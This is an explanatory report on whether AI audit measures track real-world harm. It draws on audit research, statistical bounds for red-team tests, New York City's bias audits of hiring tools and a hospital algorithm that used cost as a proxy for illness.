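# Linking what AI audits measure to real-world harm

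## Audits, criteria and harm

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an independent check of a particular system against stated expectations. Auditors work with things they can measure, such as the rate at which a hiring tool picks women compared with men, the number of security controls a company has, or how often a test driver had to take the wheel. People affected by these systems worry about losing a job, having strangers read their medical history or getting hurt in a crash. An audit protects them only to the extent that its measurements correlate with these harms. This is an empirical question that researchers have seldom checked for AI systems.

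Regulation has made the question more pressing. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a formal check that the law's requirements are met, for systems it classes as high-risk. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

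### What counts as an audit

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, complains that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) interchangeably. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit more strictly, as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target via an evaluation of articulated expectations" whose stated or implied aim is accountability.

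Independence here means that the assessors work separately from the team that built the system, though both may belong to the same company. The target must be a concrete system, or a stand-in if the product is closed. For example, auditors of Proctorio, a program that monitors students during online exams, tested OpenCV, the open-source software it is built on. Accountability means that the result informs a judgement with consequences for somebody, so Birhane and colleagues exclude papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract.

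An audit depends mostly on the articulated expectations, because an auditor needs a stated standard to compare the system with. A promise of "responsible AI" gives an auditor almost nothing to check, whereas testing could show that a scanner does not meet a promise to misread fewer than one passport in a thousand for adult travellers at a staffed border desk. The scanner promise specifies the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which the vendor offers the system. It also limits the conditions, much as the makers of driverless cars do when they describe an "operational design domain".

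Researchers define "internal" and "external" audits differently. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor under contract with the audited company as internal, including a firm it hires. Verma and colleagues use "internal" only for the company's own audit team and call independent audit firms external. A vendor that advertises an external audit may therefore have chosen and paid the auditor.

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages, though some audits skip one or more. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to recommend which loan applications to approve. Auditors first work out what could go wrong and for whom (harms discovery), perhaps because refused applicants have complained. They then decide what the system ought to achieve (standards identification). The standard can be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that the selection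 rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. Next, they measure how the system performs (performance analysis). Finally, they present their results to the company, a regulator or the public (communication and advocacy).

Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range of results before they run a test, since an auditor who has already seen a ratio of 0.78 can always find an argument for a threshold of 0.75. Setting criteria first does not guarantee that an audit will have an effect, however. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

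### From a component to a harm

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from system safety engineering to describe the steps between a measurement and a harm. That field studies how accidents arise when machines, people and organisations interact. The table shows these steps for the bank's model, with invented numbers.

| Step | Meaning | The bank's model |
|---|---|---|
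| Component | The part of the system under examination | The output: a recommendation to lend or refuse |
| Property | Something observable about that part | How approvals fall across two groups of applicants |
| Measure | The procedure that puts a number on the property | Group B's approval rate over Group A's: 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70 |
| Criterion | The standard for judging the number | The ratio should reach a threshold of 0.80 |
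| Hazard | A condition of the system that can lead to harm | The bank lends systematically less often to Group B |
| Harm | The damage people actually suffer | A family that could have repaid a mortgage goes without one |

The model fails the criterion, and the hazard is real. Yet the ratio would still be 0.70 if every refused applicant in Group B got the same loan from another bank the next morning, and the harm would then be slight. The bank could also raise the ratio to 1.00 by cutting Group A's approvals to 35%. It would then pass the audit, but nobody in Group B would be better off, and Group A would get 150 fewer loans for every 1,000 applicants.

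Something else can come between the model and the applicant, namely the rest of the system. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, treats failure and harm as separate events, because either can occur without the other. A loan officer may catch a bad recommendation in time. A model may also do exactly what its owner intended and hurt people anyway. For harms that do pass through a failure, Srivastava writes the expected loss as a product:

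expected loss per decision = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of the harm

Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses 2 applicants in every 100, loan officers catch three-quarters of those mistakes, and each one they miss costs the applicant $4,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × $4,000, or $20 per application. If the officers grow careless and catch only a quarter, it rises to $60. Auditors who test only the model will report a wrongful refusal rate of 2% in both cases.

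The formula is the chain rule of probability, so there is little in it to dispute. It needs a measure of severity that can be averaged, such as dollars or hours of outage, and Srivastava does not try to quantify harms like lost dignity. No one has shown that organisations make better decisions with the framework.

Filling in the terms for a real system takes a good deal of guesswork. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of copyright infringement by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model. The calculation starts with the model's 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. It multiplies that rate by the share of user requests that resemble attacks (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of some $31,600. The result is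 on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. Yu and colleagues offer this figure as an illustration, which is reasonable because the 1% covers all kinds of attacks, not just those involving copyright, and the result estimates a company's legal bill, which may bear little relation to what writers lose. The example still shows how many other numbers are needed to estimate harm from a benchmark score.

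### Constructs and proxies

Some problems start earlier, when auditors choose how to measure a property. In social science, a construct is what a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is how well the test measures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas into the study of computer systems. One of its examples is Universal Credit, the British benefits system, whose software calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received within a rolling one-month window. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window, and the claimant appeared to earn £2,000 a month. Human Rights Watch reported that people lost money they needed as a result. Every figure in the calculation was correct, but the construct was what a person earns in a month, and the software measured what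 they were paid within the window.

Often nobody can observe the construct, so organisations use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of graduation as a proxy for academic success and hospital readmission as a proxy for quality of care. Both are reasonable, but a college can raise its graduation rate by making exams easier, and readmission rates don't count patients who die at home after discharge.

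Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the two main threats to construct validity that they settled on. A test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something outside it. Arrests have both problems as a proxy for crime. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach observe that this definition misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of people who committed no crime.

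On this view, a test is valid only for a particular use of its scores. The bank's ratio of 0.70 is sound evidence that the model treats two groups differently, but poor evidence of how many creditworthy people go without credit. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is always a matter of degree, and that an auditor has to argue for it with several kinds of evidence, such as whether the scores agree with other respectable measures of the same thing and whether they predict what they should.

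A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test results. Such a swing is reason enough to distrust the rating. Stable scores would not have shown that the rating was accurate, though, because a model can give the same wrong result every year.

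AI safety tests tend to rely on proxies built on other proxies. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that designers commonly turn an abstract idea such as "harmfulness" into a set of prompts, then reduce the replies to a score. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users suffer roughly half as much harm, because nobody has calibrated the scale against outcomes. Only 38% of the benchmarks tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. About 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which give a rude reply and a dangerous one the same weight.

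### What the published measures cover

Rismani and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to find out how often researchers link a measure to a harm. They searched two large computing libraries for peer-reviewed papers that proposed a way to measure whether an AI system meets one of eleven ethical principles, such as fairness or privacy, and added papers from citations and expert advice. From 1,618 candidates they kept 257 papers, which yielded 791 measures. For each measure, they recorded the component it examined, the property, any stated criterion, and the hazard and harm linked to it.

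Of the 791 measures, 46.4% address fairness. Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about 90%, and very few measures address dignity or sustainability. The model is assessed by 57.3% of the measures and its output by 42.6%, with some measures covering both. About a quarter assess how users deal with the output, and 16.2% assess the input data.

Only 213 measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers proposing them discussed where to set the threshold. Some criteria were too vague to apply, such as the advice that a good explanation of a model's decision should be "stable". An auditor who uses one of the other 578 measures has to decide alone what result would count as bad.

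Most importantly, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had used evidence to trace a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced. For instance, the HONEST score gives the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive words. This is a fair measure of a hazard, but it does not show whether anyone read those sentences or how they affected readers.

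The zero result shows that people who invent these measures do not usually demonstrate that the measures track harm before offering them for use. Someone else may have done so since, and a paper that introduces a measure is an unlikely place to find evidence of its long-run effects. The database search covered papers published up to August 2023 and the team stopped collecting in February 2024, so the review misses nearly everything on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It excludes robots and vehicles by design, and it draws on computing venues, which are unlikely to publish a hospital's follow-up study or an insurer's claims data. Deciding which harm a measure points to also takes judgement, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures, and the lead author then handled most of the rest.

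Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) start from those crashes and ask whether AI auditors examine how the parts of a system work together. They write that aerospace audits rely on independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a recognised standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system.

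Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with such integration in AI. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed or sketched an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Although Davis and colleagues selected the documents for their interest in whole systems, many reported measurements of a model as if they described the system around it. For example, an audit of melanoma classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues relied on model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that a classifier flags. In a clinic, whether a patient's cancer goes untreated also depends on the quality of the photograph, what the doctor does with the flag, and whether the patient turns up for the biopsy.

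The searches for this review date from November 2024 and mostly covered academic databases, so the review includes few of the audits that companies conduct and keep private. Those audits may be better or worse. Readers can still easily check whether any single audit report confuses the model with the system by looking at what the auditors ran.

### When a test turns up no failures

Auditors often report that they ran a system many times and nothing went wrong. A piece of arithmetic known as the rule of three gives the most that such a result can support. If no failure occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To derive it, let p be the true failure rate, so that the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and find the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

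(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A claim of "below 0.1%" would require about three thousand such trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines what safety tests can show about language models. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still comply with just under 0.6% of such prompts, or nearly 6,000 in a million. A clean result is weak evidence about rarer harms. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails once in 2,000. An auditor who starts with even odds on which of the two is being tested should, after 520 refusals, still see about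 a 44% chance that it is the worse one. The test is much more informative about common failures, and Kaur, whose paper partly defends benchmarks, stresses that 520 prompts are ample for harms that occur around 1% of the time.

The rule depends on two assumptions that AI tests easily break. The first is that the trials are independent. If 500 prompts are really 50 prompts, each reworded ten times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, then n is closer to 50 and the bound is 6% rather than 0.6%. The second is that the trials resemble real use; otherwise the bound applies only to the test. Even when both hold, the rule limits only the failure rate, so an auditor who wants to make claims about harm still needs the other two terms in Srivastava's product.

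Medical researchers, who have used the rule for decades, also question how a count of zero was reached. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the side effects of treatments, advises readers who see the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. The same question applies to the person or program that marks an AI system's answers. If the marker notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

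## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, an employer in New York City may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The requirement comes from Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law is meant to prevent people from being denied an interview or a job because of their sex or race, but the audits measure only how often a tool passes people from different groups.

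### What the law requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's bias audit law and sets out its details in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion, but only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight can therefore argue that the law does not require an audit of the tool.

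The auditor must not have helped build or sell the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer still hires the auditor, so Birhane and colleagues would call this an internal audit. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The main figure is then the impact ratio:

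impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the men's is 1. The auditor calculates these ratios for the two sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the fourteen combinations of the two.

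### A ratio with no pass mark

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.9 doesn't rule out discrimination, and an employer with a ratio of 0.7 may be investigated but can still argue that the practice is necessary for the job.

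Local Law 144 uses the ratio but not the threshold. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without explaining the result or fixing anything. The city fines employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to carry out the audit, post it or notify candidates. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, which other bodies enforce, including the EEOC and the city's Commission on Human Rights.

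Without an official criterion for passing, some auditors have supplied their own. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that declared that tools had "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed anything. Another audit, based entirely on test data, came with a traffic-light dashboard with every light green.

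### How much of a gap is chance

Even the simple example leaves a good deal of doubt about whether the tool favours men. A different batch of 200 applicants would have given somewhat different numbers. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty through the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (its typical chance variation) is approximately

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5 and 100 people in each group, this comes to √(0.015 + 0.010), or 0.158. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 × e^(−0.31) to 0.8 × e^(0.31), or roughly 0.59 to 1.09. These data fit a tool that treats women much worse than men, and they also fit one that treats the sexes alike. With 10,000 applicants in each group the interval would shrink to between 0.78 and 0.83.

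This problem is worse in the city's own sample tables. In one, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The other table divides 168 applicants into fourteen groups by sex and race. The tool scores three-quarters of Hispanic men above the median but only a quarter of Asian women (3 of 12), so the women's ratio is 0.33. If the tool had tossed a coin for every applicant, groups this small would usually have shown a spread at least as wide.

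The four-fifths rule takes no account of sample size, so a tool can fail it because of one applicant in a small sample or pass it despite a large shortfall in a big one. Suppose a tool advances 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.9, well above four-fifths, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and 500 more women would have advanced at the men's rate.

The city lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish the group's size and selection rate. Wright and colleagues found that audits had omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. Omitting these ratios avoids publishing unreliable numbers, but Native American applicants then can't learn from the audit whether the tool is biased against them. Combining several years of data might make the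 ratios reliable enough to be useful.

### Scores above the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the city's impact ratio compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues point out that there is no reason for employers' cut-offs to fall at the median.

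In a hypothetical case, 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply for a job. The tool gives Group A more very high and very low scores than Group B, whose scores cluster in the middle.

| Cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio for Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Top quarter | 31 | 19 | 0.61 |
| Top tenth | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The published audit would contain only the first row, a perfect 1.00, even though an employer with time for 20 interviews would invite 16 people from Group A and 4 from Group B. The measure can also overstate harm. If an employer uses a tool only to reject the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants, a large gap at the median may prevent hardly anybody from getting an interview.

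A better measure would report disparities at every point in the distribution of scores, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. A vendor could publish these disparities as a curve for each tool, and each employer could state its cut-off so that readers can find the matching ratio. The curve would have to be based on applicants like the employer's own, but the data in published audits often are not.

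Hiring also often involves more than one filter. If a résumé screener has an impact ratio of 0.85 for some group, and a video-interview tool has a ratio of 0.85 for the members of that group who pass the screener, the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, even though each tool is above it in its own audit.

None of this tests whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure (their construct validity). The sample tool in the city's second set of tables scores applicants for "culture fit". A vendor could train such a tool to predict the wrong thing and still get equal rates for every group.

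### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

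Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A single audit can contain more than twenty ratios, many of them for small groups, so this figure is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group fell below four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed few clear trends. Either chance or different faults in different tools would produce this scatter, so a count of ratios below 0.8 is not enough to distinguish them.

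The data behind the ratios raise more serious doubts. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. The city allows an employer to rely on data pooled from several companies if the employer contributes its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide a problem at one company. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at a small employer, an impact ratio of 0.5, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at a large one. The pooled totals are 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so both employers may post a ratio of 0.95.

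Readers of a posted audit usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits of HireVue tools posted by different employers. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published results from the same underlying analyses. But JetBlue, an airline, and Burlington, a chain of clothing shops, presumably attract different applicants and set different cut-offs.

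Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the city permits when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. In some of these audits, a random-number function in the programming language Python generated the scores of made-up applicants, so the audit tested that function rather than the hiring tool. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9% of reports.

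The formula also caused problems. The city's impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did. Auditors had chosen the comparison group in different ways. For a plagiarism detector, "selection" meant being flagged for cheating. If such a tool flags 10% of Group A and 5% of Group B, Group B's ratio is 0.5, which suggests bias against Group B even though it is flagged less often. Gerchick and colleagues excluded such tools from their analysis of the ratios.

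### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered everybody else. The law requires the audit to state how many there were but leaves them out of the rates. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio might move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

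lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

If a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the comparison group's selection rate is 0.5, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. There may also be 50 applicants whose group is unknown. If they all belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate is 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30 and the ratio is 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate is 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63 and the ratio is about 1.27. The group could therefore have a serious disadvantage or a sizeable advantage even though the reported ratio is 0.9.

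On this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the worked example, if the comparison group also has 100 known applicants, this assumption puts 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in each group and narrows the range to between 0.72 and 1.12.

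The first assumption is extreme in one respect but rather mild in another, because it keeps the comparison group's rate fixed. If 25 of the unknowns belong to each group, and the tool selected all of those in the first group and none in the second, the rates become 70 ÷ 125 and 50 ÷ 125. The ratio is then 1.4, which is outside the supposed bounds. Neither calculation shows where the true ratio is likely to be.

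Employers could easily narrow the range, since they know which applicants the tool selected even when they don't know the applicants' race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report the selection rate for applicants of unknown group, which the law does not require anyone to publish. If the tool in the example had selected 22 of the 50, the first method would put the lowest rate at 45 ÷ 128 and the highest at 67 ÷ 122. The range for the impact ratio would narrow from 0.6–1.27 to 0.70–1.10.

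### Audits that never appear

The published audits may also be an unrepresentative sample. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The employers leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply well to shops or warehouses.

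People outside the companies can't tell whether most employers were breaking the law. An employer may have no hiring tool to audit. It may have decided, with a lawyer's help, that its tool doesn't carry enough weight in its decisions for the law to apply. Or it may have commissioned an audit and not published it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation because outsiders don't know whether the law applies. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

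Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, a suspiciously low share. Because this is a share of ratios, not audits, it does not directly contradict the 53% of audits in the later and larger collection. In interviews for a companion study, people who carry out these audits said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. This evidence is consistent with companies hiding bad results, but does not prove that they do.

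### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

The city relies on complaints to find violations, a weak method because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

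The 17 cases were possible breaches of the rules on auditing and disclosure, so employers could correct all of them without changing whom they interview. The Comptroller's count is good reason to think the city was not checking the paperwork properly, but it doesn't measure how many applicants a tool treated unfairly.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, these include better handling of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The department has a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. By November 2026 the department had a bigger budget, more staff and a research and analytics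 division. By then, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) calls for a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Such a study would come closer to measuring harm than an impact ratio does, but it may leave out people whom a tool has turned away, because they are not employees. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

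Federal policy, by contrast, has moved away from regulating disparate impact (unintended harm to a group). In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The EEOC has since sent the White House a plan to rescind its guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the plan covers the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines and is projected to take effect in January 2027.

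Rescission would not change how the city calculates the impact ratio, because the formula is in the city's own rule. But it would weaken the official standing of the 0.8 benchmark that most people use to interpret the result. The sex and race categories are more vulnerable to federal changes, since the city takes them from a federal workforce report, the EEO-1, which the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish.

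### The case for disclosure

Defenders of the law can fairly reply that it was meant to work through disclosure, not by banning bad tools. As Wright and colleagues describe its logic, published audits let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which gives those employers a reason to buy better ones. Publication also exposes evidence that regulators and lawyers would otherwise struggle to get. The EEOC normally sees selection rates only after somebody complains, and a posted impact ratio of 0.6 would give a rejected applicant's lawyer initial evidence. Researchers have already benefited, since Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits only because the law had made employers post them.

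The threat of a lawsuit also gives employers a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but a discrimination suit can cost far more, and no federal body has offered protection to companies that publish. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 may therefore do better to risk the fine, particularly if it expects nobody to check. Stronger enforcement by the city would change that calculation. The federal retreat makes publishing somewhat less risky, but it also removes some of the pressure that publication was supposed to create.

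Pressure from applicants looks even weaker. The students were trained and knew what to look for, yet they clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per employer and often found nothing. No one has tested whether the published ratios are linked to lost jobs, and Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

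Audits would be more useful if vendors made promises that an impact ratio could test. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", which no impact ratio could confirm. A vendor could instead promise that, among applicants for warehouse jobs at a named employer, every group of at least 1,000 people will clear that employer's actual cut-off at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If two groups of 1,000 cleared it at rates of 50% and 45%, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.82 to 0.99. That interval is entirely above 0.8, so a pass would be evidence that the vendor had kept its promise, provided that few applicants were missing group data.

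Even then, the auditor would know only about the applicants who got through the tool's screening. To find out how many suitable people the tool had rejected, the employer would have to interview a random sample of rejected applicants from each group and see how they did, which Local Law 144 does not require.

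## A hospital programme that ranked patients by predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers could check afterwards how ill the patients were because a hospital goes on treating many of those its software passes over, whereas an employer seldom finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. The tool predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

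### How the hospital used the scores

The extra care came from a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to reserve them for the patients who would benefit most. Because nobody can observe that benefit in advance, hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software to find them. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

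The tool in the study used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. From these it predicted the patient's total medical spending for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient was above the 55th, the hospital sent their doctor a summary of the patient's records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

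Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had the tool's scores, the bills and the medical records, which outside auditors rarely get. They had no contact with its maker until they had finished the analysis.

### Accurate on cost, wrong on illness

A forecast is calibrated if it matches what happens on average. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. To compare two groups, an auditor asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome:

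average outcome of Black patients with score R = average outcome of white patients with score R

The result depends on which outcome the auditor uses. The tool did well on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, a gap of only 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a gap of 4%.

The programme's scores understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Tests also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

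New York's impact ratio would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. The selection rate was therefore roughly 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients, which gives white patients an impact ratio of 0.63 and makes the tool appear biased against them. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, and a tool that ranked people by illness would have selected even more Black patients.

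### Two patients with the same illnesses

The two results are compatible because the hospital's Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and more dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Even with insurance, poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the health system.

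Suppose Anna and Beth each have four chronic illnesses. Anna lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave, and she receives $2,500 of care a year for each illness, or $10,000 in total. Beth loses a day's pay whenever she sees a doctor, so she skips some appointments and receives $2,000 of care for each illness, or $8,000 in total. The software correctly predicts from Beth's smaller past claims that she will cost $8,000, but it has no information about why she misses appointments. If the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, Anna gets a nurse, but Beth would have to develop a fifth illness to qualify.

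The same arithmetic applies at any score:

number of illnesses = predicted cost ÷ cost per illness

At a predicted cost of $10,000, patients like Anna have four illnesses and patients like Beth have five. If the cost per illness differs between two groups, a tool that predicts cost perfectly must give equally ill people different scores. More data may make the ranking worse. For example, adding the distance from a patient's home to the clinic could improve the cost forecast by lowering the scores of people who can't easily get there. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the hospital case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the target is a biased proxy.

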